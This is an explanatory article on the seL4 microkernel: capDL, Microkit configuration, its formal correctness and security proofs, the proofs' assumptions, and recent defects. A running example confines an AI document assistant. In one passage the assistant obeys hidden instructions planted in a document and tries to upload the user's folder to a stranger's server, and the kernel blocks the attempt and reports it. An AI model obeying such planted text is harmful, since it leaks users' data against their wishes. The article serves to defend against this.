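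A tool translates the file into capDL, a language for writing down which object holds which capabilities. In the description of a table, the line `1: mail (W, badge: 17)` gives slot 1 a capability to send to the endpoint "mail" with badge 17. According to the seL4 Foundation's *capDL Language Specification*, a capDL description can be used to plan a system, analyse its security, debug it or start it up automatically. It can cover every capability in the system or only those that one component can reach.

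When the machine starts, an initialiser runs first. It reads the capDL description, creates the objects, hands out the capabilities and starts the domains. The seL4 Foundation's *capDL Loader* describes a machine-checked proof for an older loader of this kind, used by Microkit's predecessor CAmkES. The proof shows that the system ends up with only the objects and capabilities in the description, plus some leftovers in the loader's own table that nothing can use once the loader has finished. It covers the loader's algorithm but not its C code. The draft paper *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Kocsis, Paturel and colleagues, 2023) reports a proof of the translation from Microkit's file to capDL. In January 2025 Heiser described the proofs about Microkit and capDL as incomplete and based on an older version, so anyone who relies on the file today also relies on some unproved tools. Microkit always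 uses the MCS kernel, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Microkit User Manual*.

### A document assistant

Suppose Alice wants an AI assistant to read the documents in one folder and email summaries of them. The assistant is a small language model that runs entirely on the CPU. A supervisor program starts the assistant and loads the folder from disk into memory, a mail gateway checks and sends emails, and a network driver operates the network card. seL4 has no files, so to the assistant the folder is a set of memory frames that contain the documents.

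In Microkit's file, the part that concerns the assistant could look like this:

```
<system>
  <memory_region name="folder" size="0x1000000" />
  <memory_region name="outbox" size="0x1000" />

  <protection_domain name="supervisor" priority="100">
    <program_image path="supervisor.elf" />
    <map mr="folder" vaddr="0x10000000" perms="rw" />

    <protection_domain name="assistant" id="1" priority="10"
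                       budget="80000" period="100000">
      <program_image path="assistant.elf" />
      <map mr="folder" vaddr="0x10000000" perms="r" />
      <map mr="outbox" vaddr="0x20000000" perms="rw" />
    </protection_domain>
  </protection_domain>

  <protection_domain name="gateway" priority="50" passive="true">
    <program_image path="gateway.elf" />
    <map mr="outbox" vaddr="0x20000000" perms="r" />
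  </protection_domain>

  <channel>
    <end pd="assistant" id="1" pp="true" notify="false" />
    <end pd="gateway" id="17" notify="false" />
  </channel>
</system>
```

The folder has 16 megabytes of memory, which the supervisor can read and write (`rw`) and the assistant can only read (`r`). The outbox is a page of memory where the assistant leaves the text of an email for the gateway, because a message through an endpoint can carry only a few hundred bytes. The assistant may use the processor for 80 milliseconds in every 100. The channel lets the assistant call the gateway, which identifies it by the number 17. The entries for the disk and the network card would follow the same pattern, and none would include the assistant.

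A designer working directly with seL4 would want the assistant to have the capabilities below. Microkit generates a similar set and adds a few objects for its own use.

| Where it is | Object | Rights or limits | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability table, slot 1 | Mail gateway's endpoint, badge 17 | Write, GrantReply | Send the gateway a request and get an answer |
| Address space | Frames holding the folder | Read | Read the documents |
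| Address space | Outbox frame | Read, Write | Write the text of an email |
| Address space | The assistant's own code, model and working memory | Read; also Write for working memory | Run the model |
| Attached to the thread | Scheduling context | 80 ms in every 100 ms | Use the processor |
| Attached to the thread | Supervisor's fault endpoint | For the kernel's use only | Nothing directly; the kernel reports faults through it |

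Slot 1 holds the only capability that the assistant can name in a system call. The others take effect through the hardware's memory tables or through the thread's own record. The assistant has no untyped memory, so it cannot create a second thread or any other object. It has no capability to its own capability table and no Grant right, so it cannot receive new capabilities or give its own away. It has no frames for the network card's registers and no channel to the network driver.

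Now suppose Alice asks for a summary of a contract, sent to her own address. The request goes through as follows:

1. The assistant writes the email into the outbox and makes a call that names slot 1.
2. The kernel finds the assistant's capability table through its thread control block, looks in slot 1 and finds a capability to an endpoint. It has the Write right, so the message may go.
3. The gateway is waiting at the endpoint. The kernel delivers the message along with badge 17 and a one-time right to reply, which GrantReply permits. The assistant pauses, and the gateway runs on the assistant's time.
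4. The gateway looks up its rule for client 17, which is to send mail only to Alice. It reads the outbox, checks the address and passes the email on towards the network.
5. The gateway replies, which uses up the one-time right, and the assistant carries on.

The assistant's only thread is waiting for the reply, so the assistant cannot change the email while the gateway checks and sends it. It also cannot pose as another client, because the kernel supplies the badge. But the kernel does not check the address or the text, so only the gateway's rule limits what the assistant can send.

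Heiser calls this kind of arrangement interposition. A program that holds a capability can use the object but cannot see what lies behind it. Alice's supervisor could later put a stricter gateway, or a person who approves each email, behind the same endpoint without changing the assistant.

Suppose one of the documents contains hidden instructions to upload the whole folder to a stranger's server, and the assistant follows them. To reach the network driver, it tries a call through slot 2 of its table. The kernel finds the slot empty and does not deliver the message. It pauses the assistant and sends the supervisor a report with the slot number and the instruction the assistant had reached. If the supervisor replies, the assistant starts again from that instruction. Otherwise it stays paused, and Alice can find out which document caused the attempt. An attempt to overwrite a document would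 end in much the same way, except that the memory hardware would catch it and the kernel would report a page fault.

Suppose Alice closes the folder while the assistant is running. The supervisor created the folder's frames out of untyped memory and still holds the original capability to each one, eight in all if the frames are 2 megabytes. The assistant's read-only access depends on copies derived from these originals. The supervisor calls Revoke on each original, and the kernel deletes the copies and removes the frames from the assistant's address space. The supervisor can still read the folder, but the assistant's next attempt to read it causes a page fault. To close the mail channel too, the supervisor revokes badge 17 and then cancels any message with that badge still waiting at the endpoint.

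Withdrawing a single memory region while the system runs requires a supervisor that uses seL4's calls directly, because Microkit's library has no function for it. Microkit does let a parent domain stop its child altogether. An assistant stopped this way keeps all its capabilities but has no running thread to use them.

Revocation also does not remove text that the assistant has already copied from the folder into its working memory, and the assistant could email that text if the mail channel is open. The supervisor can erase the text if it planned ahead and created the assistant's thread, table and private memory from a single untyped block. Revoking that block destroys the assistant, and the kernel wipes the memory before anyone can reuse it.

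## What the seL4 proofs establish

Alice's document assistant stays within its limits only if the kernel behaves exactly as its manual describes. A call through an empty slot has to fail every time, and Revoke has to find every copy of a capability. seL4's developers have proved that the kernel's C code follows its specification in every case, and on some processors they have proved the same for the machine code. They have also proved security properties that limit what one program can change or learn while it runs beside others.

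### Three descriptions of the kernel

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains in detail how the correctness proof links three descriptions of the same kernel.

The abstract specification, which is the simplest, describes what each system call does: which arguments it accepts, which errors it can return and how it changes the kernel's objects. It represents those objects with sets, lists and trees, and does not specify how the kernel stores them.

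The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. For example, it represents the capability derivation tree as a linked list in which each entry points to its neighbours. The team first wrote this specification as a program in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and ran test programs against it on simulated hardware. A tool then translated it into the language of the proof.

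The third description is the C code that runs on real machines. The team wrote it by hand to make it fast, and another tool translates it into the proof using a formal model of what C programs mean. In this model, memory is a function from addresses to bytes, as it is for the processor.

All three descriptions are represented in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof). Only a small core of Isabelle has to be correct for its checks to be sound, and Isabelle can also export proofs for an independent program to check.

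### Refinement, one step at a time

A behaviour of the kernel is a sequence of states as the programs running on it can see them. A detailed description *C* refines a simpler description *A* if every behaviour of *C* is also a behaviour of *A*:

behaviours(*C*) ⊆ behaviours(*A*)

The kernel has far too many behaviours to list, so the team used forward simulation, which reduces the problem to single steps. It needs a relation *R* that pairs each detailed state *s* with the abstract states *σ* that describe the same situation. The condition is:

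If (*σ*, *s*) ∈ *R* and *C* can step from *s* to *s′*, then there is a state *σ′* such that *A* can step from *σ* to *σ′* and (*σ′*, *s′*) ∈ *R*.

If the detailed and abstract kernels agree before a step, then whatever the detailed kernel does, the abstract kernel can take a matching step that leaves them in agreement. So if they agree at the start, every run of the detailed kernel, however long, has a matching abstract run.

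A simple example is the yield call, which a thread uses to give up the rest of its turn. If the assistant yields when the only other thread ready to run is a logging program with the same priority, the kernel has to choose what runs next.

In the abstract specification, the state *σ* contains the set of ready threads, {assistant, logger}. The kernel may pick either one or the idle thread, which does nothing, so the specification permits three states *σ′*.

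In the C code, the state *s* contains a queue for each priority. The assistant has gone to the back of its queue. The code searches the queues from the highest priority down, finds the logger first and switches to it, which gives *s′*. The *σ′* in which the abstract kernel picked the logger satisfies the condition, because the same thread is now running in both descriptions and nothing else that matters has changed.

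The proof has to work for every possible *s*, which is harder. The queues repeat information that the threads' records already contain, and the two could become inconsistent. If a queue still contained a suspended thread and the code switched to it, the C kernel would take a step that matches no abstract step. The code therefore checks that each thread it finds is ready, and drops it from the queue if it isn't. The team also had to prove that every other operation keeps the queues correct. For example, when a program changes a thread's priority, the kernel must move the thread from one queue to another before it records the new priority.

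The scheduling part of the abstract specification is so loose that even a useless kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy it. The rule that higher priorities run first appears only in the executable specification, so anyone who relies on priorities also relies on the theorem that connects the C code to the executable specification. The team proved both that theorem and one that connects the executable specification to the abstract one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

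In the proof's model, a program running on the kernel may at any moment change any memory it can reach, in any way, and make any system call with any arguments. The proof therefore covers every program that could run on seL4, including malicious ones.

### Why a deleted object is safe to replace

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the kernel can reach between calls. The team proved more than 150 of them. Some are simple, such as the fact that no object sits at address zero. Others connect distant parts of memory. For example, if a one-time reply capability to a thread exists anywhere, that thread is waiting for a reply.

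The hardest invariants to preserve concern the deletion of objects and the reuse of their memory. seL4 reuses an untyped block only when no capability to anything in the block remains. It would be slow to search the whole machine for stray capabilities, so the kernel looks only at whether the capability to the block has any children in the derivation tree. That takes one comparison of pointers. Two invariants explain why it is enough:

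1. If an object is in use, there is a capability to it somewhere.
2. If a capability refers to an object inside an untyped block, it is a descendant of the capability to that block.

If the block's capability has no children, the second invariant implies that there are no capabilities to objects in the block, and the first implies that no object there is in use. A further invariant ensures that whenever one object refers to another, the second leads back to the first. The kernel can therefore find and clear every reference to an object before deleting it, leaving no leftover pointers in its own records. Without these invariants, a program might keep access to memory that has been reassigned, which is a common way to break into ordinary kernels.

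### The result of 2009

Klein, Heiser and eleven co-authors reported the completed proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, including libraries and tool-generated proofs. Designing, writing and documenting the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, 9 for general tools and libraries and 11 for seL4 itself.

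Proving the link from the abstract to the executable specification took eight of those 11 person-years, and about 80% of that effort went into invariants. Proving the link down to C took less than three. Most of the difficult reasoning about the kernel was done by then, and the remaining work was mainly checking that the C code did the same thing as the executable specification.

Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, ordinary use in student projects and a port to Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in it. Work on the proof uncovered another 144. The first 16 didn't come from systematic testing, so the figures don't show how many a professional test team would have found.

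Most of the defects in the C code were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the Arm interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was waiting. Most of the kernel handled this correctly, but one check compared the value with zero. Many of these errors could crash the kernel or open a security hole. Simple typing errors were also common in the executable specification, which the team had tested fairly well.

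Proving the link between the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these corrected design errors, such as missing checks on what a program supplies, and the rest made the proof easier.

Changing a verified kernel also requires more proof work. Heiser's team added one-time reply capabilities after finishing the first link. The change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions about how capabilities are created, and the new proofs took about a person-year. Optimisations that programs could not observe usually needed little extra proof.

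### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, so it relied on the compiler, GCC, to translate that code correctly. GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and even a bug-free compiler can interpret an unclear rule of C differently from the proof's model of the language.

The team first tried compiling the verified kernel with CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, but the kernel crashed because its linking scripts relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. That was easy to fix. The harder problem was that kernels break some rules of C on purpose, for example by turning plain numbers into memory addresses, and CompCert's proof, as Klein and colleagues understood it, does not cover programs that do so.

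They then took a different approach and checked the output of GCC directly, one function at a time. The method has three steps:

1. A tool turns the machine code of a function back into logic, using a formal model of Arm's instructions that researchers had tested extensively against real chips.
2. Further tools convert that result, and the proof's model of the same function in C, into a common format that resembles a flow chart.
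3. Automatic theorem provers check that the machine-code version does only what the C version allows. For a loop, the tool looks for points at which the two versions can be matched up, and then proves by induction that they stay matched on every pass.

The compiler no longer has to be trusted, because any mistake it makes should cause the comparison to fail unless a flaw in the checking tools hides it.

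In 2014, the proof that seL4's compiled binary matches its C code covered the originally verified functions when GCC used its milder optimisation setting, which typically made system calls 15% to 25% slower than the usual one. With the usual setting, 214 of 266 functions passed. In *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, Heiser (2021) announced the same kind of result for RISC-V, an open processor design, the first for any 64-bit processor.

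### What correctness rules out

The team had to prove that the C code never *fails*, and they defined failure broadly. It includes a deliberate emergency stop, any access to an invalid address and any breach of the C rules in their model. Together with the match to the specification, this rules out several classes of error in the verified code:

- crashes and undefined behaviour, in which the C language places no limit on what happens next
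- use of null or misaligned pointers, or of pointers to deleted objects
- buffer overflows, in which a program supplies too much data and overwrites whatever lies beyond the space for it
- arithmetic exceptions
- memory leaks
- endless loops, since every system call finishes and returns to user mode
- missing or faulty checks on the arguments of a system call

Attackers use many of these errors to take over ordinary kernels. Some programming languages prevent a few of them by design. Refinement also rules out errors that no programming language would catch, where the code is safe but does the wrong thing. For example, a kernel could give Alice's assistant a writable copy of a read-only capability without crashing or overflowing anything, but the proof excludes this because it departs from the specification.

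seL4's record since 2009 is consistent with the theorem. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, though people have found defects in the parts the proofs leave out. The foundation promotes seL4, but the code and proofs are public, so anyone who found a counterexample could publish it.

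Researchers outside the project tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found wrong output from every one except a development version of CompCert, which they tested for about six processor-years. CompCert is a different program from seL4 with a different proof, but the result is similar evidence that proofs of this kind may hold up outside the proof assistant.

Even if the code correctly implements its specification, the specification can still be flawed. This is the LessWrong objection, and Heiser and the others had made the same point in 2009. The specification is much shorter than the code and easier to reason about, but a quick reading doesn't show whether it isolates programs from each other. The team therefore proved theorems about the specification too.

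### Integrity

Integrity means that nothing changes without authority. The integrity theorem depends on an access policy, which Klein and colleagues represent as a graph. Each program and object gets a label, and one label can cover thousands of objects. Arrows between labels show what authority one has over another. The kinds of authority include Read, Write, Receive, Grant, two kinds of sending, and Control, which means complete power over something, such as the ability to rewrite a thread's registers.

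The policy has to match the real system. A state *s* conforms to a policy *p* if no component has more authority in *s* than *p* gives it. The theorem then covers any single step from *s* to *s′* while a component *c* is running. In simplified form, it is:

For every object *x*, if *x* differs between *s* and *s′*, then *p* lets *c* change *x* in that way.

The full version lists the changes that each kind of authority allows. Write authority over a page of memory allows changes to that page, while read authority allows none. The right to send to an endpoint allows a less obvious change. A message wakes the thread waiting for it, so the kernel has to update that thread's record, which belongs to another program, and the policy has to allow for this.

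The policy must also be *well-formed* for the running component. That component must have no Control authority over anything with a different label. There must be no Grant authority between different labels, since a program that can hand over capabilities could increase another's authority. Each label must also have full authority over itself.

Because of that last condition, the theorem does not restrict what a component does to things with its own label. The kernel enforces read-only access to the pages that hold the document assistant's program code and model, but the integrity theorem does not protect those pages if Alice gives them the assistant's label. If she wants a theorem that the assistant cannot rewrite its own code, she should give the code a separate label with only a Read arrow from the assistant.

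With the folder and the code labelled separately, the theorem gives her a short list of what can change while the assistant runs:

- the assistant's own working memory and records
- the outbox, which it may write to
- the gateway's thread, when the assistant sends it a request
- the supervisor's thread, when the kernel reports a fault to it

The assistant cannot change the documents, Alice's other files or the memory of any other program. This follows from the policy alone, so nobody has to examine the language model to know it.

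The theorem gives no such list for the supervisor. The supervisor can stop the assistant's thread and rewrite its registers, so it has Control over another label, and the policy is not well-formed while the supervisor is running. Someone has to check the supervisor's code by other means. The well-formedness condition on Control applies only to the running component, so a system can contain a few powerful, trusted programs without losing the guarantee about the rest.

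### Limits on how authority spreads

The integrity theorem covers one step and assumes that the state conforms to the policy when the step begins. On its own it would be of little use, since a program might spend its first step acquiring a new capability and its second step using it. Another theorem, *authority confinement*, closes this gap:

If *s* conforms to *p*, and one step leads from *s* to *s′*, then *s′* also conforms to *p*.

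This holds under the same conditions on the policy. If the system conforms to the policy after start-up, it therefore still conforms after any number of steps, so the integrity theorem applies at every step.

This result depends heavily on the ban on Grant authority between labels, which the assistant meets because its mail capability has no Grant right. A designer who wanted two programs to exchange capabilities freely would have to put both under one label, in effect assuming that each can reach whatever the other can. For any well-formed policy, the theorem gives an upper limit on the authority a program can gain.

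The proofs of integrity and authority confinement took 7.4 person-months and about 10,500 lines, a small fraction of the effort for the correctness proof. Both properties concern single steps of the kernel, and the 2009 refinement proof automatically carries properties of that form down to the C code, so the team could work entirely with the abstract specification.

### Confidentiality

Confidentiality, the property that nothing is learned without authority, is harder to state. Comparing the states before and after a step shows whether the assistant's memory changed, but not whether the new contents depend on somebody else's secret. To find that out, one has to ask what would have happened if the secret had been different.

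Computer scientists call this kind of property *noninterference*. For seL4 the team divided the system into partitions, derived from the labels of the access policy. A second graph, calculated from the access policy by fixed rules, records which partitions information may flow between. Let *same*(*P*, *s*, *t*) mean that everything partition *P* is allowed to observe is identical in states *s* and *t*. Suppose partition *Q* runs next in both states, and one step leads to *s′* and *t′*. The condition is:

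If *same*(*P*, *s*, *t*) holds, and *same*(*Q*, *s*, *t*) holds whenever information may flow from *Q* to *P*, then *same*(*P*, *s′*, *t′*) holds.

Suppose Alice keeps her tax records in a program that has no channel to the assistant. Two states of the machine can look the same to the assistant but contain completely different tax figures. If the tax program runs for one step from each state, then by the theorem the resulting states still look the same to the assistant, so it has learned nothing about the figures. The result extends to any number of steps.

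Ordinary refinement does not preserve confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set a variable that the assistant can read to either 0 or 1. A programmer could write code that sets it to 0 if Alice owes tax and 1 if she doesn't. This code refines the specification because it always picks a permitted value, but it leaks the secret. Any choice that the specification leaves open and that a partition can see could hide such a leak, so the team wrote a second version of the abstract specification that settles all such choices.

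The kernel's scheduler also had to change. The original chose the next thread from those ready anywhere in the system, so a busy high-priority program would have revealed that it was busy by keeping others waiting. The team added a scheduler that gives each partition, or *domain*, a turn in a fixed cycle, whatever the others are doing, and uses priorities only to choose between threads in the same domain. The seL4 Foundation warns that confidentiality holds between domains, not between arbitrary threads.

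All interrupts except the timer's must also be off, because seL4 does not fully separate one partition's interrupts from another's. Device drivers must therefore poll their hardware instead. Finally, no partition may have the authority to destroy anything it shares with another, because the other could detect the deletion and treat it as a signal.

These proofs took about 40.7 person-months. Roughly half of that effort went into making the specification deterministic, changing the scheduler and repairing the earlier proofs. The theorem does not cover timing leaks because the kernel model does not include clock time.

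The restrictions are an obstacle for the document assistant. The supervisor shares the folder with the assistant and keeps the power to revoke it, which breaks the rule about destroying shared objects. If Alice wants the theorem to cover the supervisor and the assistant as separate partitions, she has to give up the ability to revoke the folder while the assistant runs, and she needs a network driver that works without interrupts.

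Alice could instead put the supervisor, the assistant, the gateway and the driver in one domain and her tax records in another, with nothing shared between them. The theorem would then guarantee that the tax records stay hidden from the whole group. It would not cover flows inside the group, but she could still apply the integrity theorem there with a more detailed policy.

Neither arrangement protects the documents in the folder from the assistant, since Alice has allowed it to read them. If the assistant, gateway and driver get separate partitions, the theorem can guarantee that information leaves only by the routes the policy allows. Suppose the policy allows flows from the assistant to the gateway and from the gateway to the network driver, but not from the assistant to the driver. Then any information that reaches the driver from the assistant has come through the gateway. Security researchers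 call a component in this position a *downgrader*. The theorem does not guarantee that the gateway blocks the information it should.

Availability, the third classic security property, means that one program cannot deny another the resources it is entitled to. For memory, Klein and colleagues derive it from the isolation that integrity and confidentiality provide together. For processor time, they rely on a separate analysis of the longest time each kernel operation can take. The original analysis was for an Arm processor that is now mostly obsolete, but Heiser reports that the group has recently redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

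### Which processors have which proofs

No version of seL4 has all of these proofs and all of the kernel's features. The proofs apply to specific configurations, each built for a given type of processor with a given set of options, and changing an option can produce a kernel that the proofs don't cover. On 32-bit Arm, for example, the configuration with the most complete set of proofs doesn't support floating-point arithmetic. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists another that does, but it has only a proof of functional correctness.

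In 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the kernel's security proofs for 64-bit Arm by proving confidentiality. This required new proof techniques. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that the registers for floating-point numbers and virtual processors can keep their contents when the kernel switches between programs. Unless the kernel handles this correctly, the next program could read what the last one left behind.

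A proof also shows that the C code of MCS, the seL4 configuration with processor-time budgets, is correct on RISC-V. The proof was finished earlier than Heiser's forecast of 2027, and Proofcraft is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation.

In late 2026 the proofs stand as follows:

| Property or feature | Arm, 32-bit (ARMv7) | Arm, 64-bit (AArch64) | RISC-V, 64-bit | Intel and AMD, 64-bit (x86-64) |
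|---|---|---|---|---|
| C code correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine code correct | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Yes | No |
| MCS | Unfinished; proved for the executable specification only | Unfinished; RISC-V proof being adapted | C code correct, since 2026; no security proofs | No |
| Virtual machines | C code correct; no security proofs | Yes, for every property proved above | Not yet in the main version of the kernel | Available but unproved |
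| Multicore | Available but unproved | Available but unproved | Available but unproved | Available but unproved |

A "yes" for C code does not always include the *fast path*, a shortcut through the kernel for the most common kinds of message. The proofs cover the fast path on both kinds of Arm processor. The Foundation lists the RISC-V proof as in progress, and the verified x86-64 configuration leaves the fast path out.

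Multicore support is the largest gap in the proofs, since almost every modern computer has several processor cores. The proofs assume that only one copy of the kernel's code runs at a time, on one core. The project's answer is a *multikernel*, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*, the multikernel proofs should be complete in the third quarter of 2028.

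The gaps in the MCS row affect the document assistant because Alice's Microkit design runs on the MCS kernel. On RISC-V, she now has a proof that the kernel's C code is correct, but nobody has yet extended the integrity and confidentiality theorems to MCS. On the other processors, even the correctness of the MCS code is unproved. If she used the ordinary kernel on a 64-bit Arm chip, she would get all the security theorems, but she would lose the assistant's time budget and the arrangement in which the gateway runs on the assistant's time.

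## What the proofs assume: unproved code and faulty hardware

Each theorem about seL4 is conditional. If the hardware and a small amount of unproved code behave as the proofs assume, no program can exceed its authority. If one of these assumptions is false on a particular machine, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to that machine.

In their 2009 paper, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware were correct, and proved the rest. The machine-code proofs have since removed the compiler from this list on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains:

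- Boot code: when the machine starts, about 1,200 lines of code set up the kernel's records and give the first program its capabilities. The proofs describe the kernel only after this code has finished.
- Assembly code: about 340 lines on Arm, and a similar number on other processors, are instructions that programmers wrote by hand. They handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware.
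- Caches and address translation: the processor keeps copies of recently used data and of recent entries in the memory tables, and the kernel has to tell it when to discard them. The proofs assume that these operations work and do not affect the kernel in any other way.
- The kernel's own view of memory: the kernel's reads and writes also go through the memory tables. The team proved a set of conditions that make this harmless, but the proof checker cannot tell whether they thought of every condition.
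- Devices: nothing except the processor writes to memory directly, or else any device that does so behaves properly.
- Leaks: the confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, which leaves out timing.
- Hardware: the processor and memory work as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with them, and they run within their normal operating conditions.
- Logic: the formal logic behind the proofs contains no contradiction, and the proof checker did its job.

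According to its release notes, seL4 16.0.0 (2026) adds context switching for at least some registers, the small stores in the processor that hold the values a program is working on. When the kernel switches from one program to another, it has to save the first program's register values and load the second's.

The logic underlying the proofs is the least worrying assumption, since a contradiction in it would be a problem for mathematics in general. The proof that the machine code matches the C code also relies on two automatic provers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation considers less trustworthy than Isabelle.

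The boot and assembly code total about 1,540 lines on Arm. By the rule of thumb that Heiser applies to Linux, they would contain roughly two to five bugs. Developers have reviewed this code by hand, and the seL4 team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to the executable specification. Other research groups have shown that assembly code and cache management can be verified too. Nobody has yet combined all these proofs in one framework.

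### Before the kernel starts

The refinement proof shows that the kernel continues to match its specification, but the boot code has to make them match at the start. If the boot code gave the first program a capability to memory holding the kernel's own records, none of the later theorems would apply, because they all assume a starting state that rules this out. Release 16.0.0 added more checks on the memory regions that the boot code receives on Arm and RISC-V.

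Firmware, the software built into a machine, starts the hardware and loads the kernel, so an attacker who controls it could alter the kernel before it runs. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* reported a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic found the flaw with an unreleased AI model and warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The flaw is not in seL4, but a server running an AI on seL4 could well start up with firmware based on EDK II.

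Many machines check a digital signature on the kernel before starting it. This stops someone from swapping the kernel file on disk, but the firmware usually does the check, so a firmware flaw can defeat it too.

### Stale copies in the processor

When Alice's supervisor revokes the folder, the kernel removes the folder's frames from the assistant's memory tables. But reading these tables from main memory is slow, so the processor usually uses copies of recent entries, which it keeps in the translation lookaside buffer. If a copy survived the revocation, the assistant could keep reading the folder without a capability to it. The kernel has instructions to clear the copies, but the proofs assume that these instructions work.

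seL4 had a similar flaw in how it wiped memory before reuse, which Alice's supervisor relies on to erase text the assistant had copied. According to the release notes for seL4 13.0.0 (2024), on some Arm chips the zeros reached a cache but not always main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still see the old contents. The developers thought an attacker was unlikely to benefit, because systems that need confidentiality already avoid reusing memory across a security boundary. Alice's plan may not avoid such reuse. If the supervisor had given the assistant's old memory to another program on such a chip, that program might have been able to read the text.

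The developers acknowledged that the flaw broke functional correctness, but only for programs that read memory in this way. The proof's model has no caches, so the memory was clean in the model.

### Defects in proved and unproved builds

seL4's developers list security defects in the notes for each release. seL4 14.0.0 (2025) and seL4 16.0.0 fixed four between them:

| Release | What could happen | Developers' rating | Where the fault was | Proved builds affected? |
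|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0, November 2025 | A program crashes the whole system | Critical | Records of virtual processors on x86 | No |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A guest and the program managing it run their own code in kernel mode | Critical | Entry to virtual machines on x86-64 | No |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A program crashes the whole system | Critical | Cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm | Yes |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | One guest changes a register that another guest is using | Medium | Register switching on Arm | Yes |

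Both x86 defects were in virtualisation code, which has no proof on those processors. The crash had been possible since version 4.0.0. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, which is building a cloud-hosting platform on seL4, found and fixed it. The other defect was far worse, because code running in kernel mode can ignore every capability in the system. It had been present since version 13.0.0, which introduced 64-bit guests on x86, and went unfixed for two years. Anyone who put an untrusted AI in such a guest, and could not trust the program managing the guest either, was relying on unproved code.

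32-bit Arm was the first processor type with a full set of seL4 proofs, yet a program with enough authority could crash the kernel on its verified builds. The C code did not check whether memory was still in use before performing cache maintenance on it. The proof did not require this check because its model assumes that cache maintenance cannot fail. On a real processor, the operation could fail while the kernel was running. Every version before the fix had the defect.

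The count of 1,540 unproved lines therefore understates how much code could go wrong, because proved code can also fail if it uses an operation whose behaviour the proofs only assume.

Alice's assistant could not have caused this crash. To cause it, a program needed either more authority over its own memory than Microkit gives to components, or untyped memory with which to create a thread that had such authority. The assistant has neither. Least authority therefore gave some protection even where the proof did not, although a supervisor written directly for seL4 would often have had enough authority to cause the crash.

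The register defect affected a value that a guest's own kernel uses when it looks up memory addresses. With the right timing, one guest could overwrite the value before another had read it. Programs outside virtual machines, such as the assistant, were not at risk. Release 14.0.0 had already corrected several other mistakes in handling the registers of virtual processors on Arm. In one of them, the 32-bit kernel did not save a register. Arm processors have so many registers that the people who write the code and the model can easily forget one.

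None of the defects that the notes for 14.0.0 and 16.0.0 describe as security-relevant contradicts a proved theorem. Each was either in a configuration without a proof or in an operation that the proofs assume to be correct. The developers listed these assumptions in advance, so they are not excuses invented after a defect was found. Caches were already on the list in 2009, 17 years before anyone reported the crash. For an operator whose machine has gone down, though, it makes little difference whether a theorem or an assumption was false.

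People also find defects while working on the proofs. On Arm, the kernel could undo a change that a program had made to a virtual machine's timer. Alison Felizzi found this defect, and Ryan Barry found it independently while proving integrity for 64-bit Arm. Barry's company, Proofcraft (2026), had finished the functional correctness proof for that processor in 2024 and completed the integrity proof in 2025. The defect had therefore survived a proof that the C code matches its specification, so either the specification contained the same mistake or the fault was in an operation that the proof assumed to be correct. Several of the faults fixed in release 16.0.0 were also found during proof work, in this case for MCS.

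### Anthropic's audit

The seL4 Foundation says the next release, 17.0.0, focused on fixing problems in unverified configurations and auditing the parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. It says the audit strengthened those parts, and it reports no defect in proved code. The Foundation recommends that users upgrade because some of the changes affect security, and it thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

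Anthropic may well have found the issues with an AI model, as it did the firmware flaw, but the Foundation does not mention whether it did. Models that are good at finding vulnerabilities make attacks on the unproved parts of seL4 more likely than in 2009. They also help the defenders, who have far less code to search than the maintainers of Linux do. But the defenders have to repeat the search whenever a release adds unproved code, as the 64-bit guests on x86 showed.

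### Processors that do not match their specification

Arm and RISC-V both have formal specifications of their instructions, and seL4's machine-code proofs build on these. Heiser points out that nothing guarantees a given chip follows its specification. Manufacturers publish lists of known errors, called errata, which often have dozens of entries for a modern processor.

Programmers can also make wrong assumptions about a chip that works correctly. Until release 13.0.0, seL4 used certain address-translation instructions on Arm's Cortex-A9 processor that Arm had documented only for the older Cortex-A8. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noticed the mistake. The chips had apparently ignored the instructions, so the mistake did no harm.

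GhostWrite, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed in 2024, was much more serious. On the C910, a RISC-V processor from the Chinese firm T-Head, some instructions for handling many numbers at once bypassed the memory tables and wrote straight to physical memory, and any ordinary program could use them. If the document assistant ran on such a chip, it could overwrite the kernel's records without making a system call, so seL4 could not block the write. The fix was to switch off that part of the processor, which slowed it considerably.

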